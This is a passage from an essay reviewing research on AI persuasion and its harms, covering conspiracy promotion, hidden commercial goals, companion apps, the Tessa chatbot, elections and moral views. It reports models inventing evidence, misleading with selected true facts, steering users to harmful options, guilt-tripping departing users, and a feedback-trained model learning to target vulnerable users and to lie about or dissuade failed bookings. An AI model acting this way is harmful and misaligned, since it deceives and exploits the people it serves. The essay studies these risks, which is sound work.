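Instructing the model to be accurate is more practical, because it takes effect before the user hears anything. In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its case for the conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the increase in belief shrank to 4.6 points. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, the model didn't argue for the theory at all,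 often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it.

Even so, the model could follow the instruction and still mislead people. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, mostly by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. The researchers call this use of true statements to mislead "paltering". A fact-checker who checked each claim in such a conversation could find nearly all of them accurate.

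In the fourth experiment, newer models were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points, and 41% to 89% of their claims in favour were false. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way, so belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. These models are no longer the leading ones, but the result shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions, and that several developers had not done so.

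Costello and colleagues also tested whether participants would spread the beliefs. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After promotion, it rose by at most 9 points, which could be chance. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, which probably limits the harm to third parties. However, nobody in the study posted anything.

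### Hidden interests

A system can also harm someone by steering them towards an option that serves somebody else. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 participants to get advice about either purchases or emotional problems. Each participant worked through three scenarios, such as choosing a fitness tracker or coping with criticism at work.

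Each scenario had a prewritten request and four options. One option suited the request best, and the researchers designed the other three to be harmful. For purchases, the harmful options were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, an over-budget product with unnecessary features, and a product with a low initial price and a costly subscription. For emotional problems, they were avoiding the problem, venting without trying to solve it, and self-blame. Participants rated the options, talked with an adviser based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

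The neutral adviser had instructions to help the user. One manipulative adviser had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and nothing for the best one. A second manipulative adviser had the same scoring system and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

| Adviser | Switched to a harmful option (purchases) | Switched to a harmful option (emotional problems) | Switched to the best option (purchases) | Switched to the best option (emotional problems) |
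|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and list of strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The paper's purchase figures are inconsistent. Its abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral adviser and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal, which would reduce the gap from 33 percentage points to about 27, still a large difference.

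The list of strategies made almost no difference to how many people switched to harmful options. A deployer therefore needs no expertise in psychology to mislead its users, and a rule against particular tactics would not solve most of this problem. Among people choosing purchases, 87% described the adviser that had a hidden goal but no list of strategies as helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Only 13% mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive, although the researchers hadn't asked about this directly.

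The main objection is that participants had nothing to lose, and so had little reason to resist the advice. The purchases were imaginary, the products had no brands and the needs belonged to a fictional user. Those who switched might have been more careful with their own money. However, the researchers had screened out people with mental or physical health conditions, some of whom might have been easier to mislead.

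A hidden interest also doesn't always lead to a bad outcome. If Ruth would have chosen the charity that pays her budgeting app even without the app's advice, she may lose only the chance to allow for the payment when she weighs that advice.

Commercial models can give customers bad advice for a business's benefit when instructed to. Jiang and colleagues tested 15 models in 540 everyday scenarios, each with two options. They recorded which option a model recommended when it had no goal, then told it to get the customer to take the other one. In one scenario, a customer with very little money asks an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it replied that "considering how tight things are right now" the customer should take the voucher.

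Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the option the business had chosen. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which did so in at most 2.1% of replies. The nine freely downloadable models promoted it in 54.1% of replies, up from 13.9% when they were given no goal, and three Gemini models did so in roughly 90%. The customers were artificial, so these figures show what the models will say, not whether real people would take the voucher, although Sabour and colleagues' results suggest that a fair number might.

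### Emotional pressure and dependence

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an AI character, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. Their persuasive aim can simply be to stop the user from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular apps, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. The researchers classed 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes as manipulative across five of the apps, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, so companion apps can evidently operate without them.

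To test whether the messages work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages modelled on those from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a farewell and its reply, then rated how likely they would be to quit such an app.

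| Reply to the farewell | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: the companion grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 48 |
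| Guilt: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. The researchers' analysis pointed to anger as a reason for all five, and also to curiosity for the fear-of-missing-out message. Guilt didn't seem to explain the effect, even for the guilt appeal, and enjoyment explained none of it. In the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite, including one who told the companion, "You take care of yourself too".

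People resented the guilt appeal and the restraint. Both made them much more inclined to leave the app, warn others about it and say that the company deserved a lawsuit. The fear-of-missing-out message, which held people longest, had no detectable effect on any of these. A company that tracked its cancellations would therefore learn to drop the guilt appeals and keep the fear-of-missing-out messages. If Ruth tried to end her chat with the charity's bot and it replied, "Before you go, can I tell you about one little girl?", she would probably stay to listen and not feel badly treated.

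These results are only weak evidence of serious harm. People stayed for an average of 98 seconds after the most effective message, compared with 16 after a neutral goodbye. So short a delay doesn't establish dependence, and a single chat with an unfamiliar companion can't show the effects of a year of daily use. A guilt appeal may well have more force when it comes from a companion the user has come to love. De Freitas and colleagues also note that companion apps can relieve loneliness, so some of the time people spend on them is beneficial.

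The evidence for dependence comes from observing real use. Sharma and colleagues found users who called Claude "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it "you know better than me". Others had it write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and apparently sent them almost unchanged. Some later regretted it, with comments such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".

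The most common severe problem, conversations that could distort the user's grasp of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, although a service with hundreds of millions of users would still produce many of these. The study cannot establish whether the assistant made people dependent or whether people already inclined to defer sought it out. It does suggest that users can become dependent on an assistant that nobody designed to keep them using it.

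### Training that finds susceptible users

The routes so far involve a message that might work on anyone. A system trained on pledges, sales or approval can also learn to treat people differently according to what works on them. Suppose 2% of the charity's donors are unusually prone to guilt. A guilt appeal gets a pledge from 80% of them but from only 5% of everyone else, while a plain appeal gets a pledge from 30% of both groups. The overall pledge rates would be:

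$$\text{plain appeal to everyone: } 0.30$$

$$\text{guilt appeal to everyone: } 0.02 \times 0.80 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.065$$

$$\text{guilt for the 2\%, plain for the rest: } 0.02 \times 0.80 + 0.98 \times 0.30 = 0.31$$

If the system can recognise guilt-prone donors from what they write, training will favour the mixed approach even if nobody intends it to. The most effective message for these donors is the same whether they make up 2% or 50% of all donors, although a system with few examples may take longer to learn it. The charity would see its pledge rate rise from 30% to 31%, and couldn't tell from that figure that the system had begun to single out guilt-prone donors.

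Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now obsolete model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model played a therapist to people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Most users rewarded responsible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to give in. The model learned to identify that 2% from their background details and encourage them, and kept giving everyone else appropriate advice. When the researchers had it reason in private before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as for the user's own good.

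Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to prevent harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In one where flight bookings kept failing, this filter stopped the assistant from lying that a booking had gone through, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

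Later studies support parts of this account. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on the preferences of simulated customers, voters and social media users, and most kinds of harmful content became more common. Some of their headline figures sound alarming because they are relative. For example, the reported 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing was an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% in the share of sales pitches with misrepresentations. False content in social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for one model but fell for the other. Humans also found the trained model's product descriptions more appealing, preferring them in 56% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou measured dishonesty in general, but not whether the models aimed it at particular people.

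In Sharma and colleagues' feedback data from real users, conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions got a higher rate of thumbs-up than the baseline. This makes it more credible that some users would reward harmful replies, which Williams and colleagues had to assume. It doesn't show that training on such ratings has led any system to target users.

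More recently, Jiang and colleagues found that models may target people without being specially trained to, as long as they have a goal. They wrote pairs of customer messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now", and measured how much more often a model used the customer's situation as a reason to take the business's preferred option. Among the downloadable models, having a goal increased this behaviour by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for financially comfortable ones, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. Of all 15 models, 12 exploited customers' distress or money trouble.

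Not every sign of vulnerability made the models more exploitative. They exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who said they understood it, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. But Ruth mentioned money trouble, and a bot told only to "get a pledge" might reply that £5 a month is ideal for people on a tight budget.

The strongest objection to these concerns is that nobody has shown a system learning to target susceptible people when trained on real users. Simulated people can also be a misleading guide to how real people respond. After a sales pitch, Chen's simulated customers kept considering the purchase 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. A tactic that looked effective in training might therefore fail with real customers, but the trained system would still use it.

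Learned targeting requires only that some people reward a harmful message and that the system can identify them from what they say. Both conditions seem likely to hold in fundraising and sales. I therefore consider learned targeting a serious possibility for any system trained on its own results, though we don't know how often it happens.

### When pressure strengthens resistance

Pressure can also have the opposite of its intended effect, which is why motivational interviewers avoid arguing for change. Researchers call this a backfire effect, and it would be a harm if a health coach caused it, even if the coach's aim was good.

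*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found signs that persuasive chatbots can backfire. In the study, 336 Americans rated their support for defence spending, then talked with a chatbot that was neutral, argued for cuts by appealing to pacifist values, or argued for increases by appealing to economic conservatism. On average, the two persuasive chatbots moved people in the intended directions. But a third of the conservatives who talked with the chatbot arguing for cuts hardened their position, as did more than half of the liberals who talked with the one arguing for increases.

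These shares probably overstate the problem. The study was small and exploratory, covered one topic and lost 178 of its original 514 participants. Some people also change their answers between surveys for no particular reason, and a before-and-after comparison would count any such change away from the chatbot's position as backfire.

Larger studies have found little evidence that attempts to persuade people push them the other way. Wise and colleagues cite replications with thousands of participants and dozens of divisive issues, in which factual corrections generally moved people towards the facts. In the large UK experiments on political persuasion, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved further towards its position than participants as a whole. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism, in a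 study with 616 participants. On average, opinions moved towards the model's position, whether it maintained that feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The model flattered or avoided challenging nearly everyone. This affected how people felt about the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved.

Persuasive messages rarely backfire on average, though they may still do so for some individuals, especially when a message conflicts with their values. Outside a study, people who dislike the pressure may leave. Chen's real non-buyers tended to say "not now" and fall silent. A smoker who feels hectored by a coaching app can delete it and lose its help, perhaps without changing their opinion of cigarettes at all.

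## What makes a topic sensitive

A topic is sensitive if a wrong or unwelcome push can seriously harm some of the people likely to discuss it with the system. Someone recovering from anorexia who takes a chatbot's advice to count calories, for example, may relapse, and the illness can be fatal. By contrast, a smoker who deletes a pushy coaching app can download another one next month.

Whether a system's influence is harmful depends on the combination of topic, user and direction. On the topic of food, encouragement to eat less can help an overweight man with diabetes and endanger a woman with anorexia, but encouragement to eat regular meals could help her recover. A list of sensitive topics is only a rough guide to where harm will occur, because it leaves out who the user is and what the system is encouraging them to do.

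### Four tests

How sensitive a topic is depends partly on how serious an error would be and whether the person could undo it. Someone can cancel a monthly payment after losing £5 or £10, but nobody can take back a donated kidney. Delay can also be irreversible if the choice has a deadline. Some errors are small for each person but large in total. A wrongly persuaded voter may lose almost nothing, but a chatbot that sways thousands of voters the same way could decide a close election.

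A second test is how many of the likely users are vulnerable, which depends on where the deployer puts the system. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that about 8% of women in the Western world have an eating disorder. The share among visitors to an eating-disorder charity's website is surely much higher. Screening helps, but the questionnaire used in the paper detects about 90% of people with anorexia and only 55% of those with purging disorder, so it would wrongly pass the other 45% as safe to talk to.

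A topic is also more sensitive when reasonable people disagree about the right answer. Well-informed people agree that smoking causes cancer but disagree about whether abortion is wrong, so a deployer can't defend trying to change users' views on abortion by saying that it led them to the truth. Public controversy alone doesn't show reasonable disagreement, since many people hold beliefs about vaccines that the evidence contradicts. Reasonable disagreement can also remain when most experts agree. Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, tested a chatbot that argued for letting people buy and sell kidneys, partly because moving people towards an expert consensus seemed more ethical. About 80% of economists support the idea, compared with 44% of the public. Economists can estimate how many lives a kidney market would save, but they have no special authority on whether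 it would exploit the poor.

The remaining test is whether the deployer has standing, meaning a role that entitles it to take a side. A campaign may urge people to vote for its candidate, and a doctor may urge a patient to stop smoking. An electricity company has no standing to do either. Users can also give a deployer standing by asking for its help. A financial interest can weaken that standing, as when a clinic earns a fee for each patient it recruits to a study.

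A conversation can be sensitive by one of these tests but not by another. Nearly everyone agrees that a suicide helpline should try to keep callers alive, and the helpline has standing to do so, but the topic is still sensitive because a caller could die because of an error. A campaign's chatbot has standing to argue about taxes even though reasonable people disagree about them.

### One technique, five decisions

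Motivational interviewing draws out a person's own reasons for change and gives less attention to their reasons against it. The table applies the four tests to five decisions that a chatbot could influence this way.

| Decision | Result of a wrong push | Vulnerable users | Reasonable disagreement | Who may take a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking | Usually a failed attempt | Few | Very little | Health services, or anyone the smoker asks |
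| Losing weight | Possibly an eating disorder or a relapse | Many, and hard to spot | Depends on the person's health | A clinician who knows the person |
| Ending a pregnancy | Irreversible either way, with a deadline | Those under pressure from family, a partner or money | Deep | Nobody but the woman |
| Leaving a religion | Possible loss of family, friends or home | Those who depend on believers | Deep | Open advocates, but not a supposed counsellor |
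| Joining a drug trial | Possible lasting side effects | Seriously ill people with few options | Nobody yet knows whether the drug helps | Nobody who gains from recruitment |

For smoking, the technique is acceptable even with someone who hasn't decided to quit. The chatbot may pass over the fact that cigarettes help her relax, but she knows this already, and it is unlikely to make smoking the better choice. The coaching should stop if she says she doesn't want it.

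Weight loss is a harder case, because wanting to lose weight doesn't make it safe. Someone with anorexia can give many reasons to lose weight. A chatbot that reflected and affirmed those reasons would be using the technique correctly, but it would also strengthen the illness. Coaching is acceptable when someone has checked that the user would benefit from losing weight. It should stop if the user shows signs of an eating disorder, even if they want to continue.

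Suppose a pregnant woman tells a chatbot, "I can't afford a baby, but I keep thinking about names." A system that favours ending the pregnancy would ask about the money, while one that favours continuing it would ask about the names. The two systems could lead her to opposite decisions using only her own words. The technique becomes unacceptable here once the system chooses which half of her sentence to pursue. It can ask about both instead. If she has already decided and wants help booking an appointment, the system can help, but it should still listen if she has second thoughts.

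Leaving a religion raises the same problem, complicated by the fact that most people accept open persuasion by missionaries and atheists. Their listeners know who is arguing for a view and can answer back. An interviewer who draws out only a believer's doubts is gentler, but the believer feels that she reached the conclusion herself. A chatbot can reasonably help someone who has decided to leave her religion and wants to know how to tell her parents. If a believer asks whether doubt is normal, the chatbot shouldn't treat the question as an invitation to lead her out of the religion or back to it.

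Researchers run a drug trial because they don't know whether the drug works, so they can't say that joining is the right choice for a particular patient. A dying patient may say, "This is my last hope." An interviewer looking for reasons to join would repeat her words back to her, but an honest researcher would correct her if the trial offered little chance of benefit. Once a patient has given informed consent, a chatbot could help her keep her appointments, as long as it never discourages her from withdrawing.

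Selective listening is therefore acceptable only when the reasons it leaves out are unlikely to change the right answer. This is often the case when users choose the goal themselves, but not always, as anorexia shows.

### Tessa

When a chatbot tries to change behaviour, it matters a great deal which behaviour it encourages. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders, but it began giving diet advice. NEDA had funded the project since 2018, according to The Register's *Eating disorder non-profit NEDA pulls chatbot for bad advice* (2023). Psychologists at several universities wrote the conversations, and a company called X2AI, now Cass, ran the software.

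The chatbot, Tessa, took users through an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and critical comments. It was meant to make the thin ideal less influential among women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but didn't yet have one. The researchers excluded volunteers who screened positive for an existing disorder and gave them information about other help, including NEDA's human helpline. The designers wrote the replies in advance to control what Tessa said.

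Even scripted replies could be badly unsuited to what a user had said. During development, Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one answered, "When I was underweight and could see my bones". Tessa called it "awesome" that the user could remember feeling confident. Chan and colleagues found such errors by reading the transcripts, which took them at most 60 hours over six months. They replaced much of the automatic praise with neutral wording and used an algorithm to detect whether a comment was positive or negative. They found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 lines of user comments.

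*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that this algorithm means Tessa was never truly rule-based. That is a fair use of the term, but an algorithm that helps select a prewritten reply can't compose a diet plan.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports a trial in which 700 high-risk women were randomly assigned to use the chatbot or join a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell further in the chatbot group, by 0.20 SD after three months and 0.19 SD after six. The chatbot made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women had absorbed the thin ideal. But at both points, chatbot users had about twice the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder as women on the waiting list. Because the comparison was with a waiting list, we can't tell how much of this came from the programme and how much from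 getting some attention. The results are still useful for something so cheap to run.

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year, Cass added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could write replies that no psychologist had seen. The trial had not tested this version, and it offered little evidence about people who already had an eating disorder, even though such people were likely to visit NEDA's website.

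In March 2023, NEDA told its helpline staff and volunteers that the helpline would close. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) quotes an email to volunteers that described a "pivot" to AI-assisted technology and named Tessa as the resource. The helpline's paid staff had unionised days earlier, and one of them called the closure "union busting". NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said the closure had business reasons and Tessa was never a replacement. But the board's chair had told staff in a recorded meeting about "a transition to Tessa". The closure also removed the service to which Tessa's designers had referred people too ill for the chatbot.

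Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tested the chatbot Tessa in late May. According to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*, she asked whether she could lose weight safely "without engaging my eating disorder". Tessa answered that recovery and intentional weight loss "can coexist", the Daily Dot reported. It suggested losing one to two pounds a week, with no more than 2,000 calories a day and a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. It also recommended that she weigh herself weekly and told her where to buy calipers to measure body fat. Maxwell said that this advice "might sound benign to the general listener", but that a focus on weight loss fuels an eating disorder.

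KSHB's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'* describes a similar response to Alexis Conason, a psychologist who told Tessa that she hated her body. NEDA dismissed Maxwell's account, then deleted its statement, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). On 30 May, less than a day after receiving her screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

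#### Who was responsible

NEDA's explanation changed. In a statement to Cheddar's *How Chatbots Are Replacing Humans on Eating Disorder Help Line*, it said that someone had "hacked" Tessa and that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Thompson later said that Cass had added the feature without consulting NEDA. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, replied that NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. Without the contract, outsiders can't tell who is right. Futurism also reports that Rauws defended Tessa, saying it performed "really well" in most cases and told users to consult their healthcare provider. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the design team, said the team had scripted every response because AI "isn't ready for this population".

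However, NEDA had already received warnings. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder association, complained that Tessa was telling users to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. Someone quickly removed the advice, but nobody admitted to writing it. Rauws said it came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team's script had never contained it. Rauws also told Michigan Public that NEDA had reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature earlier in 2023. Thompson didn't know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA knew the feature had given an unsuitable answer before Maxwell tried it.

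The best-known conversations came from an advocate and a clinician who were testing Tessa. They show what it advised, but not how many patients received or followed such advice. NEDA couldn't rely on the trial because the programme used in it encouraged women to worry less about their weight, while Tessa advised Maxwell to do the opposite.

### Candidates and ballot measures

When a chatbot pushes a voter the wrong way in an election, the harm falls mostly on the public rather than on the person talking to the chatbot. How far a chatbot can move voters varies a great deal between elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans to rate their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, about two months before the 2024 election. Each participant then talked for around six minutes with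 a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, and likely Harris voters moved 1.51 points towards Trump. But Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* puts the shift towards Trump at more than two points. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

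The researchers also ran a smaller experiment, with about 500 people, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and the chatbots moved opinions by roughly 10 to 14 points. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, points out that the measure divided the parties less than the presidential race did. Most Americans had heard the arguments about Trump for years, but many had probably heard few about psychedelics, so a new fact could make more difference.

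This explanation is plausible, but other results complicate it. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points on candidates for national office. So views on the American presidential race may have been unusually hard to change, rather than views on the ballot measure unusually easy. Sheen tested whether familiarity matters by asking 867 Americans about either kidney markets or free trade. Sheen expected views on kidney markets to shift more because fewer people had thought about them, but the chatbot moved both by about the same amount. A deployer therefore can't safely assume that people will resist persuasion on a familiar topic or yield to it on a new one.

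A large shift can be harmless if voters who know little about a ballot measure are learning something true and useful. But in all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. An election authority that gave both sides the same chatbot with the same instructions could still misinform one side's audience more.

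It is also unclear how much these shifts would affect an election. Science Media Centre Spain quotes an outside expert who notes that the participants had volunteered and that nobody measured how they voted.

### Moral questions

Several experiments have changed people's views about right and wrong. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as a rule against killing, and the other favoured whatever would produce the best overall outcome. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone once more.

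In half the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce a better overall outcome. In the other half, it would not. A method called process dissociation uses both kinds to separate concern for outcomes, $U$, from concern for rules, $D$:

$$U = r_{\text{worse}} - r_{\text{better}} \qquad\qquad D = \frac{r_{\text{better}}}{1 - U}$$

Here $r_{\text{better}}$ is the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the act would improve the overall outcome, and $r_{\text{worse}}$ is the share they reject when it would not. Someone who rejects 5 out of 10 harmful acts that would improve the outcome and 9 out of 10 that would not has a $U$ of 0.4 and a $D$ of about 0.83. This person is swayed by good outcomes but still objects strongly to causing harm.

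Each chatbot strengthened the kind of concern it expressed. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 SD in concern for rules and 0.98 SD in concern for outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73 SD. However, participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their conclusion about a particular case without changing their general outlook.

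The second experiment partly answers this objection because it also measured support for policies that the chatbots had never mentioned. After either discussing the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or judging them alone, 274 Americans rated 11 such proposals. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the rule-based chatbot, by increasing concern for rules, made people less willing to vote for each of the 11. The estimated effect was largest for a policy on abortion freedom. Other policies concerned euthanasia, mandatory vaccination and restrictions on guns. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect.

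These estimates describe only one route of influence, not the whole difference between the groups. The researchers randomised the chatbots but not people's moral outlooks, so something else about the participants could explain part of the link between outlook and policy views. If the result holds up, though, a chatbot could affect opinions about abortion by discussing imaginary dilemmas, which few deployers would think to list as a sensitive topic.

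In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underqualified relative. A chatbot then argued for leniency on acts that a person had rated above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness on acts rated below it. Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, average ratings of the acts the chatbot had defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. For the 26 people whom the chatbot had urged to judge some acts more strictly, average ratings of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7.

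A weakness of this design is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, and people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a less extreme one the next time anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled this out as the explanation, but a stronger test would choose the direction of persuasion at random. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the hidden aim, because participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one, but people can like a chatbot while knowing that it is trying to persuade them.

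How people change their minds matters as much as how far they change them. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that an AI's moral advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. This suggests that many people were deferring to the AI instead of following an argument. Deferring to a reliable source makes sense for a drug dose, but on a moral question that divides thoughtful people, it leaves someone with a new opinion without understanding why they hold it.

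Moral persuasion does not always last. In Sheen's first kidney-market experiment, a short exchange with an older model, GPT-3.5, raised support by about 0.6 points on a nine-point scale. By seven weeks, the change no longer differed detectably from that of a control group who had only written about their own views. Sheen describes the change as durable because support was still above its starting level after 18 weeks.

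### Whether to bar some topics

One response to these risks is to ban persuasive systems from certain topics. The main advantage of a ban is that it is fairly easy to apply. A deployer can tell that a conversation is about abortion much more easily than it can tell whether the user is vulnerable, or whether the system is drawing out only the user's reasons for one side. A ban also doesn't depend on the system following its instructions, which the election chatbots did unevenly, or on the provider keeping the version that was tested, which Cass changed.

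The case for a ban is especially strong where a deployer has no standing to take a side, because the ban then takes away nothing the deployer was entitled to. For elections, the argument concerns the public as well as the user. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes the political scientist Lisa Argyle, who calls persuasive and politically biased fabrications "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance".

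But some persuasive conversations on these topics do good. A ban on discussing weight and eating would have prevented Tessa's diet advice, but also the scripted programme that may have kept some women from becoming ill. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* describes a scripted chatbot meant to increase people's motivation to start eating-disorder treatment while they wait for it. Its developers designed it with people who had recovered. Fitzsimmons-Craft is now leading a trial of another prevention chatbot, for 13- to 17-year-olds, which again excludes anyone who already has an eating disorder, according to the registry record on Syfrah.

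Crisis support makes the problem with a ban even clearer. *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing* (Pellemans, Salmi and colleagues, 2024) describes how human counsellors at the Dutch suicide-prevention service 113 use motivational interviewing in online chats with people who are thinking about suicide. The researchers propose using AI to give these counsellors feedback, not to replace them. Even trained counsellors found it hard to draw out enough reasons for change. This is a good reason not to give the job to an untested chatbot, but it is not a reason to avoid trying to persuade someone to stay alive.

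Correcting false beliefs also means talking about contested subjects. AI dialogues have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and researchers have tried similar conversations on vaccines and climate change. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that chatbots reduced polarisation among Americans on the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month. Lower polarisation isn't necessarily an improvement, because people can converge on a mistake, and a company has no obvious right to decide where the middle should be.

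Corrections may also fail with the people who most need them. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, reread the transcripts of an earlier experiment on conspiracy beliefs and found that the most committed believers often resisted the chatbot's arguments, sometimes because they thought it was naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". Wardle and colleagues warn that such conversations could reinforce a belief. That risk is a reason to keep checking for this effect, but people can resist an argument without becoming more convinced of their own view, and average belief in that experiment fell.

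The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* adds that a system rewarded for leaving opinions unchanged might stop people from changing their minds when they want to. It proposes comparing an AI's influence with that of deliberative polls, where ordinary citizens study and discuss an issue before giving their views. This could be a reasonable standard for policy questions, but it wouldn't help a woman decide whether to continue a pregnancy, since the average conclusion of a well-informed group doesn't settle what she should do.

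A better rule would bar particular kinds of persuasion instead of whole topics. A rule against encouraging weight loss on an eating-disorder site would have prohibited Tessa's advice to Maxwell but allowed the body-image programme. On whether to end a pregnancy or leave a religion, the rule would have to bar persuasion either way, but the chatbot could still answer factual questions and say where to find help. Open campaigning could continue under rules about accuracy, because campaigns are entitled to argue for their own side.

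Such a rule is harder to enforce than a ban, because the direction can change mid-conversation. A health service's chatbot might begin by correcting a parent's false belief that a vaccine causes autism, which is a matter of evidence. If it then argued that the state should make the vaccine compulsory, the parent could know all the facts and still reasonably disagree.

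## How harm is tested for

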